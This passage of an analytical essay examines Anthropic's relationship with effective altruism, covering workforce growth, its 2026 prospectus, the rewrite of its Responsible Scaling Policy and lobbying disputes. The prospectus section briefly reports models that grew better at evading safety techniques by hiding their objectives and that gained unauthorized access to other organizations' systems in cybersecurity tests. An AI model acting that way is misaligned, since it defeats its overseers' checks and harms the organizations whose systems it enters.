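Most of the growth is recent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has worked at Anthropic for about nine months. That would mean roughly 2,650 of the current staff joined after February. In late August, Fore (2026) still put the workforce at "more than 2,500", a figure that was probably several months old. Given this growth, Zarkesh could reasonably claim to have been "an early employee" despite joining more than three years after the company's founding.

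This dilution would have happened whatever Anthropic's leaders said. For half of today's staff to be effective altruists, the company would need about 2,650 of them, equal to nearly a quarter of all the people who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

But a small share of such a large workforce can still be a lot of people. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that co-founder Jack Clark has signed the pledge, as have Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell, and that dozens and perhaps hundreds of other employees have "almost certainly" done so too. This is an informed guess. If 100 employees had signed, they would make up about 2% of the staff, compared with less than 0.01% of American adults, even if every signer in the world were American. Effective altruists can therefore be a small minority at Anthropic and still be far more common there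 than almost anywhere else.

The growth makes the prediction that distancing widened the pool look better supported than it is. A denial could only reassure candidates who had heard of effective altruism and disliked it. There must be some in the technology industry, but none of the recruits whose reasons are public has mentioned it. Money is a simpler explanation for the growth. Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion in January 2025 to $1.5 trillion at the public offering, a 25-fold increase in under two years, though each old share gained less because the company issued new ones.

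Anthropic's leaders seem more worried about attracting people who want to get rich than about scaring off people who dislike effective altruism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that every candidate goes through a "culture interview", which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. According to Fortune, Amodei said in February that he spent a third, or perhaps 40%, of his time keeping the company's culture good.

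This concern predates the fortune. Vendrov recalls that in the early days, after a sushi chef came to the office one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

Anthropic can select for the motives that many effective altruists have by asking about the mission, without mentioning the movement. The question probably works better as a signal of the company's values than as a filter, because a candidate who mainly wants the shares can guess the right answer. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the center.

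### Whether the labs owe the movement credit

The charge of ingratitude is also strongest in recruiting. Donors linked to effective altruism funded much of the early research on AI safety and paid the salaries of people who later became experts in it. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith for nearly seven years while he developed his views on AI, and Anthropic then hired him. According to this argument, the labs take trained people and early money from a community that others built, then tell journalists that they hardly know it. The community loses its best people without getting credit for them, and politicians still blame it when they attack "doomers".

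Defenders can reply that the labs give a great deal back. Karnofsky argued that a leading AI company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. Employees have also promised large donations, which Anthropic partly matches, and Transformer expects effective altruism to have an "outsized influence" on where the money goes. The movement also wanted its people to work at the labs. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI largely to be close to a leading lab, and a careers organization that recommends jobs at Anthropic cannot easily object when people take them.

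That last point is a good answer to the accusation of taking people, and people decide for themselves where to work anyway. The promised donations are a weaker answer for now, because most of the money hasn't reached any charity yet. Money also can't fully replace experienced staff. A small nonprofit that loses its best researcher to Anthropic and receives a large grant from Anthropic employees two years later still has to find someone who can do the research.

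None of this is a reason for the labs to withhold credit from the movement, and giving it would do them very little harm. An executive who believes the company has repaid the movement in research and donations could say so, which would require acknowledging the connection.

Anthropic's relations with the AI safety community have since worsened over more serious matters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the public offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. If safety researchers become harder to recruit in 2027, disputes like these will be a more likely cause than Daniela Amodei's comments to Wired.

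No known study separates the effect of the leaders' statements from the effects of pay, prestige and growth. A good study would need records that only the companies have. Researchers could count applications from people with ties to the movement in the months before and after the Hard Fork and Wired interviews, and compare the trend at Anthropic with the trend at OpenAI. Records of offers these candidates turned down would be even more useful, especially if the company had asked them why. Researchers would also have to account for the shrinking pool of candidates, because the movement was recruiting fewer people after FTX failed.

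## Effects on lab strategy

Anthropic's conduct can help explain why its leaders distanced themselves from effective altruism.

People at Anthropic and OpenAI who distanced themselves from effective altruism may have been protecting their company's reputation without changing their goals. They may really have moved away from the movement's priorities, or they may have been accurately describing themselves as people who had always accepted some of its ideas and rejected others.

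| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation management | Anthropic keeps working on the movement's priorities and avoids only the name | It drops those priorities when they become expensive |
| A real move away | Anthropic cuts back on those priorities after late 2022 | Costly work on them continues or grows |
| An accurate report | Anthropic acts on the same selection of EA ideas before and after FTX failed | Its priorities change suddenly in late 2022, or its leaders use the label in private |

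If Anthropic's priorities stayed the same, it could have made the statements either to protect its reputation or to describe its relationship to effective altruism accurately, so its conduct can't easily show which. Conduct is a better test of whether Anthropic really moved away from the movement. The seven founders may also have had different motives. None of the explanations implies that the statements changed Anthropic's strategy, since a company can change its language and its plans in the same year for unrelated reasons.

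### What Anthropic told investors

Executives about to sell shares want their company to sound like a safe investment, but investors can sue them for leaving out a serious risk. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

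Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The page count is weak evidence of concern, because lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong. The content is more unusual, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

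Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger. In his view, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as routine, and tried to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company." He also thought it understated its willingness to pay for safety. A warning that is extreme by Wall Street's standards can still seem mild to people who think AI might kill everyone, so the two readings are compatible.

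In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" that they had founded largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The company also kept its legal purpose, which refers to humanity's long-term benefit, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less.

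Nolan lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the most striking risks in the prospectus. If the share price depends partly on what people think of him, he has a financial reason to avoid an unpopular label like "effective altruist". This makes it plausible that he avoids the label to protect his reputation, but he had already declined it on Hard Fork more than three years earlier, when Anthropic was a much smaller private company.

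Effective altruism is not a prominent theme of the prospectus. Neither Mills's summary of its warnings nor Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways mentions the movement. The omission is weak evidence of distancing, because companies rarely discuss their founders' moral philosophy with investors, and it would be expected under all three explanations.

### Whether distancing helped in Washington

Declining the effective altruist label did not keep Anthropic out of political trouble. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided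 appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

In June the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. While the models were unavailable, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to consider the government's power to shut the company down.

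These disputes were about military contracts and control of powerful models, so Anthropic's leaders could not have settled them by describing their philosophy differently. Some conservatives criticized the company's business conduct. In August, Bokhari (2026) complained in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* that the company had "refused to embrace openness and competition."

Opponents still tied Anthropic to effective altruism, most thoroughly in the September memo that circulated in the White House. They could point to old donations, investors and family ties, which Anthropic could not erase by changing what it said in interviews.

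Distancing was not enough to protect Anthropic, but it may have prevented something worse. This is hard to judge without an otherwise similar company that embraced the effective altruism label. Sam Altman criticized the movement harshly and OpenAI did not receive the Pentagon's designation, but the comparison is weak because the designation came out of a dispute over Anthropic's own contract.

### The commitment to pause

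Anthropic's biggest change to its safety commitments is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

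In October 2024, Anthropic described itself as committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

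Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every rival at or near that level can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

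Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. The pressure to cut corners would be greatest in such a race, though Anthropic also thinks stopping alone would do the most harm then. The promise to use a lead for safety may not provide much time either. In a critical essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the lead to be less than a month.

Anthropic added some new checks in exchange. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies create anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In some cases it must also get an outside review, and the reviewers may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. (Open Philanthropy disclosed ties of just this kind when it funded OpenAI in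 2017.)

Later versions made smaller changes. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. It also gave the trust power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps a separate set of commitments that depend on competitors.

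### Why an effective altruist led the change

The loosened policy is not strong evidence that Anthropic moved away from effective altruism's priorities, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he posted on the EA Forum, he took "significant responsibility" for it and said he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

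The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from thieves working for foreign governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would be capable enough to require this protection within two years. Karnofsky's main objection was that he saw no plausible way to build such strong defenses in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

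He also doubted that a company that stopped on its own would persuade anyone else to stop. There may be a long period, which he calls the "grey zone", when a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk from its models was low. Nine months later, after running a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused on evidence like that would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

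Karnofsky wants safety rules to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain." GiveWell compares charities in a similar way, by lives saved per dollar. An effective altruist could therefore favor the looser policy without giving up the movement's ideas, so the change is weaker evidence of a real move away from effective altruism than it first appears.

Commercial pressure could still play a part despite his involvement, because his method counts harm to the business as a drawback and his wife owns shares in the company. He denies valuing business goals for their own sake and says burdensome rules with small benefits would turn people against safety work.

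Critics have a good case that Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily think the company had committed to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

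On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what such policies had originally promised. One pointed out that an early description discussed escape clauses. Another thought it would be "kinda weird" for a company to promise a delay "if needed" but mean only if its rivals delayed too. Anthropic's 2024 summary of its commitment, quoted above, contains no exception for careless rivals. People who relied on it have a fair complaint, even if the new policy proves better.

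### Priorities that continued

Anthropic continued to spend money on other safety work. In October 2026, Dario Amodei responded to criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, by listing choices that he said had cost the company commercially. These included supporting California's AI safety law, delaying a powerful model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and blocking biological questions so aggressively that it inconvenienced legitimate users. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange.

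Amodei chose the examples, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several of them. But Zarkesh, who quit the company, also credits it with delaying its next major training run, moving many researchers from improving AI's abilities to making it safe, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic would have had little reason to do these things if it had lost interest in catastrophic risk.

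Karnofsky says the old scaling policy has made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built better filters largely because the policy required them, and departments with other priorities had to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Research on whether AI systems might have interests or experiences has continued too. Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* cites a Financial Times report from June 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all expanded their research into machine consciousness. This is evidence against a broad retreat from the movement's more unusual interests. But the subject is now a weaker sign of EA influence than it was in 2025, since two much larger technology companies also study it.

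The continued safety work is evidence against a complete move away from EA priorities, but it fits both of the other explanations. The best argument that Anthropic's founders described their views accurately is that they disagreed with many effective altruists from the start. They founded a company to build powerful AI, which many in the movement thought nobody should do. A founder who made that choice in 2021 could sincerely resist the label without having changed their mind after FTX. The disagreement doesn't explain why the founders' public answers were sometimes vague about their ties to the movement.

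### The argument that Anthropic abandoned its principles

Some critics think Anthropic dropped both the effective altruism label and the principles behind it under commercial pressure. On the EA Forum, they have accused its leaders of breaking assurances that it would not advance AI's abilities, and have urged its staff to treat it as an ordinary AI company until it has stronger oversight.

Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on improving AI's abilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as desirable. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the last step, since he identifies recursive self-improvement as the core business plan and says Anthropic told investors it would lose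 to its rivals without self-improvement.

Commercial pressure is one explanation for this drift, but Zarkesh thinks altruism was also responsible. If Anthropic's staff believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and they can justify weakening a safety rule that would slow it down. The argument is strongest if competitors are untrustworthy, so the staff also have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. On this account, the company could make the same choices as a profit-seeking one even if its staff all still thought like effective altruists.

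In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a prominent AI safety researcher, judges Anthropic's leaders by their own stated beliefs. He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

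Soares thinks Amodei has failed to do so, partly because he is not frank enough in public. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he really believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to describe the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high." Elsewhere, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Soares's criticism does not depend on any connection between Amodei and effective altruism.

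Critics also object to Anthropic's lobbying. In October 2025, Amodei cited the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A year later, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that lawmakers would treat a company's own draft as its request.

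Calvin acknowledged that the draft also contained some good provisions, so it differed from a ban that left nothing in place. Mowshowitz was harsher, and thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. Amodei conceded to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the episode better.

Anthropic says it has kept to its founding plan. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially, prompting other companies to compete on safety. Amodei gave Calvin the same defense and added that the strategy works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. After a White House agreement on superintelligence, Anthropic had said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place."

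That defense depends on whether Anthropic's example improves safety at other labs more than its competition speeds them up. Two critics of Anthropic accept part of the argument: CA23 thinks the company has probably improved some rivals' safety practices, and Zarkesh credits it with valuable research and important precedents. But Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has sped up the race significantly and made cooperation harder by distrusting OpenAI and China so much. Nobody has measured both effects, so neither side can show that it is right.

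Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbot can do now. She says the company is now dropping the "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing. She is partly objecting to the priorities that effective altruists want Anthropic to keep.

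Anthropic and effective altruists distanced themselves from each other. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics come from the effective altruism movement, and Nolan reports that prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with the company before it went public. "EA company" described Anthropic less accurately in late 2026 than in 2022, partly because many effective altruists no longer wanted to be associated with it.

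### OpenAI's strategy after the board crisis

There is no good evidence that OpenAI changed its strategy because it rejected effective altruism. The clearest change was to its board, which after the November 2023 crisis lost both directors with strong ties to the movement. OpenAI released ChatGPT and took billions of dollars from Microsoft while those directors were serving, so its commercial strategy predates their departure. Before it replaced any directors, OpenAI had also denied that they were effective altruists.

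Jan Leike complained in 2024 that products had taken priority over safety. This problem may have begun after the crisis, but it may also have existed earlier, since Toner and McCauley had made similar complaints about safety reviews before they left.

More recently, Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, which Anthropic still favors. But it has also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and roughly indicate how capable it is. Labs usually keep these numbers secret. Zarkesh considers their release "a true olive branch", because companies that want to slow down together need a shared measure of progress. OpenAI may also expect a limit based on perplexity loss to suit it better than it would suit its competitors.

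Both decisions came long after the board crisis, and neither has a documented connection to effective altruism. Better evidence would be a policy that OpenAI adopted at the request of directors with ties to the movement and dropped after they left. The closest example is Toner's attempt to add a safety expert to the board, but she says Altman was already stalling it while she was a director.
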